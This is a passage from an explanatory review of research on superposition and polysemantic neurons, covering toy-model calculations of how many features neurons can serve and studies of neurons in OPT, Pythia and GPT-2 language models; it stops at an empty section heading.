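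A researcher could therefore find a feature in a layer's neurons even if the network never uses it. Hänni and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about linear probes. Counting how many features a neuron "serves" calls for similar caution, because the count could include combinations that the network doesn't use.

### How many features can a layer compute?

The number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, but computing new features takes many more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for tasks such as pairwise ANDs, a layer with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

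The proof counts the tasks that one architecture must be able to handle. Suppose we want to choose any list of M pairs and have the network compute their ANDs in that order by setting its weights. Each list needs different weights, so the weights need on the order of M log M bits to distinguish the lists. A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of M log M. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function, and a version of it holds even if the network gives wrong answers on some inputs.

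If the constants are 1 and the logarithms are base 2, a layer of 1,000 neurons could compute at most about 100,000 features, or 100 per neuron. Sharing neurons may therefore multiply the number of features by a large but not exponential factor. The same limit applies even to reordering existing features.

The first construction by Hänni and colleagues computes about m²/2 features with far fewer than m neurons. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the construction doesn't have to fit its inputs and outputs into n dimensions. Its readout has a separate set of weights for each pair, and those weights hold the information that Adler and Shavit count. The limit applies when inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition, which is closer to the situation inside a transformer.

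Adler and Shavit also found a construction that comes close to the limit, with a width proportional to √M log M for M ANDs. For features that appear in only a few ANDs, it gives each AND its own small random set of neurons, called an output channel, and connects both inputs to that set. With a million ANDs and constants of 1, the layer would have about 14,000 neurons. Each AND would use about 14 neurons, and each neuron would help compute about 1,000 ANDs. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input its own random set, which works better for features that appear in many ANDs. Adler and Shavit's full construction uses different techniques for the two kinds of feature.

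The construction is designed for inputs with very few active features. Its width grows in proportion to v·2ᵛ, where v is the number of features active at once, so going from two to 10 multiplies the width by 1,280. It is hard to see how a transformer layer with a hundred active features could work this way, although a less exact method might scale better.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

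A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training produces them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler and Shavit, working with Dan Alistarh, found their output channels in small trained networks by examining the weights alone. Different channels shared neurons, so the neurons were polysemantic even though each channel had a clear purpose.

Training can also produce a circuit that the theory didn't predict. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs with a limited number of neurons. The network learned a simple, dense circuit with binary weights, unlike the sparse random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. The same task can therefore be divided among neurons in quite different ways.

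In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a model that led to a dispute about whether training had produced computation in superposition. The model has 50 ReLU neurons and must compute ReLU(x) for 100 rare features, each between −1 and 1 when present. The obvious solution gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the others. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is present, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the features similarly, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

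Bhagat and colleagues disagreed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). The model represents its features as random directions that overlap slightly, and it has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. Together, these mix a little of every feature into the answers that the network has to match. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is essentially

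$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where M is the accidental mixing. The network could beat the obvious solution by fitting part of Mx, without computing any extra ReLUs. When they removed the mixing, trained networks no longer beat the obvious solution, and for small M the advantage grew roughly in proportion to its size. They also took a network that had learned with the mixing and continued its training without it. Its loss immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or above. They hadn't fully worked out what the network was doing, but these tests are strong evidence that its low loss came from the mixing.

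In a sequel, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the square of each error to its fourth power. An invented example shows why the change of loss matters. Suppose one of 100 features is on with strength 1. A network that shares its neurons among all the features might output 0.7 for that feature and 0.1 for each of the other 99, which should be 0. A network that handles only half the features makes no error half the time and an error of 1 the other half.

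| Solution | Average squared error | Average fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 features exact, 50 ignored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 100 features share neurons | 1.08 | 0.018 |

With squared error, the many small errors add enough to the loss that training favours ignoring half the features. Raising errors to the fourth power makes the small ones add almost nothing. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments, training with squared error still gave the obvious solution of ignoring half the features, while every exponent above 2 that they tried spread the error evenly over all 100 features.

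They then found that each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and that the readout approximately inverts this code. Since there are twice as many features as neurons, each neuron responds to about 12 features on average. To check that the combination identifies the feature, they placed the activations produced by one feature on a second feature's neurons. The network's strongest output was then the second feature.

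A simplified network with the same combinations but only three adjustable parameters had about 1.1 times the trained network's loss, still far below that of the obvious solution. Hand-designed combinations worked almost as well as the learned ones, so it seems to matter little which neurons a feature gets, as long as the combinations don't overlap too much.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a network with one hidden layer and 100 independent features. The result also depends strongly on the loss. With the same features and the same 50 ReLU neurons, one loss gives half the features a neuron each, while another makes every feature share several neurons with others. Language models train on cross-entropy, and it isn't obvious which of these two losses it resembles more. If later layers can tolerate many small errors but not a missing feature,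 sharing neurons would be the better solution for language models too.

Evidence from large models is still indirect. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. The deep networks of Hänni and colleagues need such correction, but a network with one feature per neuron could also benefit from it, so finding it doesn't show how many features each neuron serves.

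## Can a neuron that rarely fires still respond to several features?

In the toy networks described so far, neurons usually served several features because the network represented more features than it had neurons. If superposition were the only reason for sharing neurons, activations sparse enough to prevent it would leave each neuron with one feature. Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models on this principle. They expected the models to predict text less well than ordinary ones, but thought monosemantic neurons would make them useful enough for research to justify the loss.

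### Training with one active neuron at a time

Researchers have tried several ways to make activations sparse during training, going as far as one-hot activations, where at most one neuron in the layer is active on any token. This rules out superposition in its usual form, because every activation vector lies along one neuron's axis. Two features then either activate the same neuron and share a direction, or activate different neurons and have perpendicular directions.

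The neurons were still polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach was "fundamentally non-viable". They don't report how many neurons stayed polysemantic, so their conclusion rests mainly on their explanation of why this happened.

If one neuron in a one-hot layer responds equally to two features, the layer's activations are the same whichever feature is present. A change of basis therefore can't remove this polysemanticity, although it can for the two rotated features described earlier.

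### One neuron and four features

Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a small calculation. Every token has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The layer has one neuron, which is either on or off, so the network makes one prediction for each state. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct next token.

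If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly on a quarter of tokens. On the rest, it has to divide its prediction equally among three next tokens, so the loss is

$$\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network can always narrow the next token to two options, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions than a monosemantic one, even without superposition.

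The loss in this example equals the entropy of the features minus the entropy of the neuron's state. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, and so how much we learn by observing it. An on/off neuron has the highest entropy when it fires half the time. A neuron reserved for one rare feature is nearly always off, so its state carries little information. Its state carries more information if the neuron also responds to other features.

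With three one-hot neurons and eight equally common features, the layer has four states, one for each neuron and one in which none fires. The loss depends on how many features share each state:

| Features in each of the four states | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.01 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 0.87 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.76 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.69 |

The first row is the monosemantic arrangement, in which each of the three neurons responds to a single feature of its own and the other five features activate none of the neurons. The last row has the lowest loss, and all three of its neurons are polysemantic.

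A neuron can respond to several features and still fire very rarely. With 100 one-hot neurons and 1,010 equally common features, the best arrangement puts 10 features in each of the 101 states. Each neuron then fires on about 1% of tokens and responds to 10 features. The loss is 2.30, compared with 6.14 if each neuron responded to only one feature.

ReLU neurons aren't limited to on and off, so the network can also share a neuron by giving each feature a different activation level. If a neuron takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four features, suitable output weights can make the correct token the most likely one for each feature, and large enough weights bring the loss close to zero. This would arguably count as superposition by the stricter definition, since the features share a direction and a nonlinear decoder can still recover them. Bricken and colleagues exclude this case by assuming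 that the neuron is binary.

### Competition for neurons

The result depends on how many features there are per neuron. Two one-hot neurons have three states, since either one can fire or both can be silent. With four equally common features, the best arrangement divides them among the states in groups of 1, 1 and 2, with a loss of 0.35. If the silent state represents the group of two, both neurons are monosemantic. The loss is the same if one of the neurons represents that group instead, so only a third of the optimal assignments are fully monosemantic.

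The one-hot rule helps. Without it, both neurons could fire at once, and the layer would have four states, enough to identify all four features. The loss could then approach zero, but each neuron would respond to two features.

More generally, k one-hot neurons can be monosemantic only if the other n − k features share the silent state. With equally common features, this is optimal only if n − k is at most 2, because otherwise moving a feature out of the silent state reduces the loss. If n − k is at most 1, every feature gets its own state, and the best solution must be monosemantic. So one-hot activations would produce monosemantic neurons only in a layer with nearly as many neurons as features. A layer with 512 neurons could represent at most 514 features this way, which seems far too few for a language model.

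### Common and rare features

Features in real text are not equally common. If the eight features have frequencies of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, halving each time until the last two, which are equal, the best arrangement for three one-hot neurons is monosemantic. The three most common features each get a neuron, and the other five together occur on only 12.5% of tokens, so confusing them adds little error.

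Word frequencies fall less steeply than that, roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With eight features that follow this pattern, the monosemantic arrangement has a loss of 0.51. The best arrangement gives the most common feature its own state while all the others share, and has a loss of 0.47. Sharing is still better, but by much less than when the features are equally frequent.

The calculation also assumes that every feature predicts a different token. If two features predict some of the same tokens, merging them raises the loss less. Suppose that x or y follows feature A, and y or z follows feature B, with equal probability. On these tokens, merging A and B raises the loss by 0.35, compared with 0.69 if they shared no next tokens. Cross-entropy therefore favours merging features with similar effects. A neuron that combines two kinds of legal text might look like a monosemantic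 neuron for a broader feature, so the calculation alone doesn't show that merged features will be unrelated. The evidence that they are unrelated comes from the training result, where the neurons were hard to interpret.

### Squared error instead of cross-entropy

Language models are trained with cross-entropy loss, but toy models often use squared error. Bricken and colleagues note that with squared error, monosemantic and polysemantic solutions may have the same loss, and that the monosemantic solution can have a lower loss when features differ in importance.

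Both cases occur in the four-feature example if the network has to output 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others. When a state contains g equally common features, the best output is 1/g for each, with a squared error of 1 − 1/g. Averaged over all inputs, the error is

$$\frac{\text{number of features} - \text{number of states}}{\text{number of features}}$$

The sizes of the groups cancel out. With four features and one neuron, the error is 0.5 whether the neuron fires on one feature or two. With unequal frequencies, the two losses can favour different arrangements:

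| Frequencies of A, B, C, D | Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | A | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | A and D | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The losses differ because squared error levels off as a group grows, while cross-entropy keeps rising. Going from two candidates to five raises squared error from 0.5 to 0.8, and it never exceeds 1. The same change raises cross-entropy from 0.69 to 1.61. Squared error therefore penalizes leaving many features in one large, confused group much less than cross-entropy does.

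*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) found a related pattern in a toy model. The best solution tended to represent the most important features monosemantically, represent less important ones polysemantically, and ignore the least important. Squared error doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons, though. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses sparse autoencoders, wider one-layer networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. It attributes their polysemanticity to features that often occur together, combined with the need to rebuild activations accurately under a limit on the code. The four-feature example excludes this cause because its features never occur together.

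### Penalising a neuron for firing

One-hot activations limit how many neurons fire at once, but not how often any one of them fires. Penalizing each neuron's firing rate encourages monosemantic neurons more directly. If we add λ times the firing rate to the cross-entropy loss of the single neuron with four equal features, the total loss is 0.82 + 0.25λ when the neuron fires on A alone and 0.69 + 0.5λ when it fires on A and B. Firing on A alone gives the lowest loss when λ is between about 0.52 and 2.25. In this range, the penalty makes the neuron monosemantic, but its predictions are worse than without the penalty. Above about 2.25, the loss is lowest if the neuron never fires.

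With more features, it is harder to choose the penalty. If the neuron fires on a share q of tokens, it lowers the cross-entropy by the entropy of its state, so the net benefit is

$$-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)-\lambda q$$

This is highest at

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}$$

The penalty therefore determines how often the neuron should fire, not how many features it should respond to. At λ = 3, the best firing rate is about 4.7%. If each feature is present on 0.1% of tokens, the best number for the neuron to respond to is 47.

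The neuron responds to just one of these features only if λ is between about 6.5 and 7.9. In that range, a feature present on 1% of tokens isn't worth representing, because at λ = 7 representing it would lower the loss by only 0.056 and add a penalty of 0.07. In this example, a stronger penalty leads to fewer features per neuron, as claim (c) predicts, but no single penalty suits both common and rare features.

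### Polysemanticity by accident

A neuron can also end up responding to several features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity, because it results from the random initial weights and the course of training and isn't necessary for a low loss. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the work, demonstrates it in a toy model similar to the ReLU output model, with at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n). The model has no biases, and each input has one active feature. The training loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations.

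Let W_i be the list of weights from feature i to the hidden neurons. Without interference from other features, the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero weights at the same constant rate. A weight therefore grows only if its size is above

$$\theta=\frac{\lambda}{1-|W_i|^2}$$

(This leaves out a constant factor in the training speed.) As W_i approaches length 1, the threshold rises and more weights fall below it. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. In the end, only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

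The same neuron may have the largest starting weight for two different features, which has probability 1/m for any given pair. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If they have opposite signs, the features form an opposite pair like those described earlier, and the output ReLU removes the false readings. Nothing then pushes the features apart, so both stay. Half of all collisions are of this kind, which gives an expected number of polysemantic neurons of roughly

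$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac12=\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons, and still about four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks over this range and found the formula fairly accurate. The layer would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

The L1 penalty in this model makes activations sparse, and each feature ends up with a single neuron. But two features can still share a neuron, because the penalty acts on each feature's weights separately, and sharing a neuron doesn't increase the penalty.

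The mechanism doesn't carry over directly to feed-forward layers. The hidden layer in this model has no ReLU, so a neuron can be positive for one feature and negative for another, whereas a ReLU neuron's output is never negative. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that features could share a neuron for other reasons, such as occurring in different contexts that the rest of the network can distinguish. They also report that noise in the neurons can cause incidental polysemanticity.

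The features in the experiment never occur together. If they did, two features with opposite signs would partly cancel, and training would favor separating them. One reader of the earlier report predicted that this would leave much less polysemanticity, possibly none. Lecomte replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring.

If some polysemanticity is accidental, a small change during training might remove it. The report suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. This would not help if there were too few neurons for the features.

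### Steering training towards monosemantic neurons

Toy models can also be designed to favor monosemantic neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix, then trained a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were active at a time. To test a neuron, they activated each feature by itself and called the neuron monosemantic if a single feature caused more than 99.9% of its total response.

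Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. This is consistent with negative biases filtering out interference, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all the biases near −1. No neuron could fire at first, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate and training could proceed, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with no increase in loss.

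Even these networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions. When Jermyn and colleagues changed the number of input dimensions to 32 and 128, they counted 33 and 130 polysemantic neurons. Together, these neurons act roughly like a linear layer, adding a small amount to each feature's output in proportion to its apparent strength.

The best network trained with an L1 penalty on the activations was about as monosemantic as the networks with negative starting biases. Too strong a penalty hurt performance, and too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons. In this task, pressure towards sparse activations produced neurons that respond to one feature each, as claim (c) predicts.

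Jermyn and colleagues also report that "naive sparsity", meaning sparse weights rather than sparse activations, made performance much worse. Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, so to reduce the computation that width requires, the team removed random connections before training and kept them out. Removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same amount of computation.

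Most of these experiments used twice as many neurons as features. With 256 to 512 neurons, the negative starting biases still produced more monosemantic neurons, but the loss was slightly higher. With more than 512, the more monosemantic networks had the lower loss. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that networks become polysemantic because they have too few neurons.

Neurons also became more polysemantic once about 16 features were active on an average input, and almost none were still monosemantic at about 128 active features, twice the number of input dimensions.

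The task also used squared error, which can give monosemantic and polysemantic solutions the same loss. When Jermyn and colleagues had the network compute absolute values as well as recover the features, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. A negative starting bias was then not enough by itself, and the biases also had to decay more slowly. A year later, Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn and Schiefer, wrote that work on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to the original task.

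## What do the neurons of trained language models respond to?

In the toy models, researchers chose the features and could change one thing at a time. They cannot do this with a trained language model, so they run text through it, record when each neuron fires, and try to work out what the inputs that activate it have in common. Few of the models they study use ReLU, so much of the evidence comes from models with GELU or gated SiLU layers, whose neurons rarely output exactly zero.

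### Dead neurons and token detectors

The main evidence on ReLU neurons comes from OPT, a family of language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including court opinions, medical abstracts and code. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, and looked for neurons that never fired.

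In some layers in the first half of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead, meaning they never fired, while practically every neuron in the second half fired at some point. The layers with the most dead neurons were also the ones whose remaining neurons fired least often. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that what neurons respond to depends on how many concepts their layer handles per neuron. Early layers mostly process words and short phrases, and a wide layer can have dedicated neurons for many of them. Later layers process finer distinctions in meaning, which are too numerous for each to have its own neuron. This would fit the toy models, in which features often shared neurons when there were more features than neurons.

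They then counted how many different tokens account for at least 95% of each living neuron's activations in the first half of the network. For a substantial share of neurons in the largest models, one to five tokens were enough. Some of these neurons also fire at least 95% of the time when one of their tokens appears, and those tokens together cause at least 95% of their activations. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of these "token detectors". The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling".

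The test counts weak activations as well as strong ones, so passing it is unusually good evidence that a neuron responds to one thing. The detectors in each layer also seem to respond mostly to tokens that earlier layers do not detect. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000.

More than 80% of the detectors have write directions that point away from the tokens they detect. For example, the neuron that detects "school" makes "girl", "boy" and "district" more likely as the next token and "school" less likely. It therefore helps predict the next word while removing information about the current word from the token's vector.

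These early layers look like a good case for claim (c), since they are very sparse and contain neurons that respond to one word each. But the detectors make up only about 0.2% of the model's roughly 2.4 million neurons (64 layers of 36,864). The selection method also favours rare firing, because a neuron that responds to at most five tokens will usually fire rarely. A neuron that fires rarely doesn't necessarily respond to few tokens, though. The model's detector for "he" and "him" must fire far more often than a neuron shared by 40 unrelated words that each appear once in 100,000 tokens.

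The 350-million-parameter OPT model is an exception. It also uses ReLU, but it applies LayerNorm after each attention and feed-forward block instead of before. It has no dead neurons, and its activations don't concentrate on a few tokens as they do in the other models. Its activations are less sparse and its neurons are less specific, as expected from claim (c), but the different LayerNorm placement could have caused each difference separately.

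Wild and Anderson also found the fewest neurons in use in the first layer of their six-layer ReLU model, but they interpret this pattern in almost the opposite way. They describe two extremes. A layer can spread information over a shared set of neurons that take continuous values on every token, or it can have many neurons that act as on/off switches and are usually off. Because the few neurons still in use in the first layer fired often, they place that layer nearer the shared extreme and the last layers nearer the on/off one. They did not examine what the neurons responded to, and their model differs from OPT in depth and training. The two studies differ on whether the neurons still in use in early layers are specific.

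### Neurons that respond to position

Some neurons in OPT models respond to a token's position, regardless of the text. Voita and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's activity depends on a token's position in a passage of 2,048 tokens. They found neurons that fire only within certain ranges of positions, whether the text is an encyclopaedia article, a maths problem or code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons have similar activation patterns, shifted by different amounts, that together cover every position. The larger models lack such finely tuned neurons and encode position less precisely.

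Position neurons show that a neuron can be specific without being sparse. A neuron that fires at every position after the 1,024th responds to a single simple property, but it is active on half the tokens of a full-length passage of 2,048 tokens. Because they respond to position, these neurons also fit poorly with the idea that each key in a feed-forward layer matches a pattern in the text.

### Searching for a feature with sparse probes

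In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started by choosing more than 100 features, such as French text, Go code and passive verbs, and then searched for neurons that track them. They used seven Pythia models, which have GELU layers and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They used sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a feature is present. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, whereas a k-sparse probe can use at most k. If a probe with one neuron works well, that neuron alone carries most of the information about the feature.

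For each feature, Gurnee and colleagues collected labelled text and recorded the neurons' activations. They kept up to 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between text with the feature and text without it, chose k of these, and trained a classifier on them. They then scored it on new text with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P, the precision, is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and R, the recall, is the share of true cases that it finds. The table gives average scores for the best layer in each model.

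| Number of neurons | Largest difference in average activation | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

On average, one well-chosen neuron does nearly as well as eight. But eight random neurons score 0.76, so even neurons with no special link to a feature carry a lot of information about it. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the neuron for that feature. Random layers raised the same problem in the theory of computation in superposition.

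If a probe scores poorly with one neuron but well with several, the feature could be in superposition, or it could be a combination of simpler features. For example, a probe for athletes might need several neurons because the model has a separate neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in particular sports. When they averaged the activations for each token, most of these neurons turned out to respond to the sport in general, and the one that had seemed to respond to hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

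### Compound words in early layers

The clearest sign that features share neurons came from 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their separate words. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fired on the whole term but not when either word appeared with a different word, and found many that separated the two cases almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, however, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant".

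The model can still distinguish the phrases by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but their summed output separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Suppose each neuron outputs 2 on "social security" and up to 3 on its other phrases. No threshold on a single neuron can isolate "social security". But if each of the other phrases activates only one of the three neurons, the sum never exceeds 3 on those phrases, while it reaches 6 on "social security".

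Phrases are well suited to this arrangement because only one two-token phrase can end at any token. They are also either present or absent, so the model doesn't have to preserve an intermediate strength. For similar reasons, when features never occurred together, the toy models stored them in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. There are two reasons to think that superposition, rather than a rotation of features that don't overlap, made these neurons polysemantic. First, single neurons predicted the compound terms better than random combinations of neurons did, which suggests that the neuron axes matter. Second, there are probably far more phrases and names to recognise than neurons. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues think it probably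 stores facts about more people than that. This is plausible, but nobody counted the features, so the evidence for superposition is partly indirect.

In early layers, researchers found neurons shared among two-token phrases in Pythia and neurons dedicated to single tokens in OPT. The difference is partly due to what they looked for. The number of possible two-token phrases is the square of the number of tokens, so a smaller share of them can have their own neurons. Model size may also matter, since a layer in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons, less than a quarter as many as a layer in the largest OPT model. Voita and colleagues also found OPT neurons specialised for phrases of two or three tokens, and the gap between large and small models was even wider for these than for single tokens.

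### Context neurons in middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues expected features of a whole passage, such as its language, to have dedicated neurons. These features matter for many predictions, and two of them can be present at once, which makes sharing a neuron more harmful to the model's performance. To find such neurons, they averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes on these averages to identify the passage's language, programming language or source.

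The probes found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that are active almost only in French text, Go code or patent documents. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" in Go but not in the other programming languages tested, so it may help the model distinguish between uses of the same token.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the neurons' roles by setting them to zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons, and other neurons may carry the same information.

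The French neuron also fires on some French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not fire in comments. Gurnee and colleagues think the context neurons are monosemantic but emphasise that this is extremely hard to prove. A neuron might also respond to features so rare that they hardly appear in a sample of ordinary text.

A context neuron's firing rate depends heavily on the text used to measure it. The French neuron would fire rarely on a mostly English collection and often on French novels, although it would respond to the same thing in both.

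### Large weights and negative biases

The third piece of evidence from Pythia is in the weights. Gurnee and colleagues started from an idealised case in which n features, only one of them present at a time, have directions spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions. A separate ReLU neuron reads each feature. To give 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others, the squared length a of the directions and the bias b must satisfy

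$$a\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)=1, \qquad b=-a\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

With five features, this gives the pentagon's squared length of 1.45 and bias of −0.45. Ten features need a squared length of 5.24 and a bias of −4.24, and 20 need 20.4 and −19.4. More features therefore require longer read directions and more negative biases.

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's read direction by its bias and found that the large negative values were mostly in the first quarter of the layers. We would expect this if the thresholds of early neurons filter out interference, as in claim (b), but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could have another cause.

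The pattern is much weaker evidence about whether neurons are polysemantic. In the circle, features share the two dimensions of the input, but each has its own neuron, so every neuron is monosemantic. Negative biases also distinguished the monosemantic neurons in the toy networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that crowded token vectors and shared neurons may occur together, but their measurement is direct evidence only of the crowding.

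### Neurons that recur across training runs

A year later, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for neurons that appear whenever a model is trained (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024). They reasoned that if five models with different random starting weights all develop a neuron that fires on the same inputs, that neuron is more likely to represent a real feature. They studied two sizes of GPT-2 and the 160-million-parameter Pythia, all of which use GELU.

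They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated each neuron with every neuron in the other four versions and, as a baseline, with random mixtures of those neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a single neuron exceeded its best correlation with a mixture by more than 0.5, on average across the four versions. In the larger GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia and about 4.2% in the smaller GPT-2.

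Universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and others to medical text. Compared with other neurons in the same layer, they had larger weights and more negative biases, and they fired less often. (For GELU, Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its pre-activation was positive.)

This is the closest that observations of ordinary models come to supporting claim (c), and depth can't explain the result because the comparison is between neurons in the same layer. But universality is only a proxy for interpretability. Gurnee and colleagues examined the universal neurons by hand and did not examine the others in the same way, so we don't know how many rarely firing neurons have no clear meaning.

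The distribution of a neuron's pre-activations may be more informative than its firing rate. Most neurons had roughly Gaussian pre-activations, whereas those of the universal neurons were usually negative and occasionally very positive. Suppose two neurons each fire on 2% of tokens. One has Gaussian pre-activations with a mean 2.05 standard deviations below zero, so its skew (a measure of lopsidedness) is 0 and its kurtosis is 3. The other's pre-activation stays at −1 and jumps to 5 whenever a certain feature appears, which gives a skew of about 6.9 and a kurtosis of about 48.

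Even the shape of the distribution can't prove that a neuron responds to one feature. If the second neuron jumped to 5 on 20 unrelated features, each present on 0.1% of tokens and never together, its skew and kurtosis would be the same. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the text that activates the neuron.

### What strong activations hide

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by reading the text that activates it most strongly, but this can be badly misleading. The Pythia neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven" is one example. In a search over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those examples would conclude that the neuron responds to one thing. The strongest activations of many neurons in the toy networks that computed absolute values were misleading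 in the same way. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which mainly concerns vision models, cites work in which researchers could easily manipulate explanations based only on the strongest activations.

A neuron can also have a high summary score for one feature while responding more often to others. In the Pythia study, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings. This can happen because titles are much more common in a test set than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of title tokens and 1% of other tokens. Its F1 score is 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of both. If only 0.5% of tokens in ordinary text belong to titles, the neuron fires on 475 title tokens and 995 other tokens in a sample of 100,000.

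In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to try to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with GELU layers. As *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes, GPT-4 read text that strongly activates a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the real values. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), the average score was 0.15, and only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored above 0.8. Scores were lower in deeper layers.

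Low scores don't necessarily mean that most of the neurons are polysemantic. A neuron may score low because it responds to a single feature that is hard to describe in a sentence, or because GPT-4 missed the feature. More capable explainers achieved higher scores, which suggests that the low scores were at least partly due to the explainer.

### Small circuits of neurons

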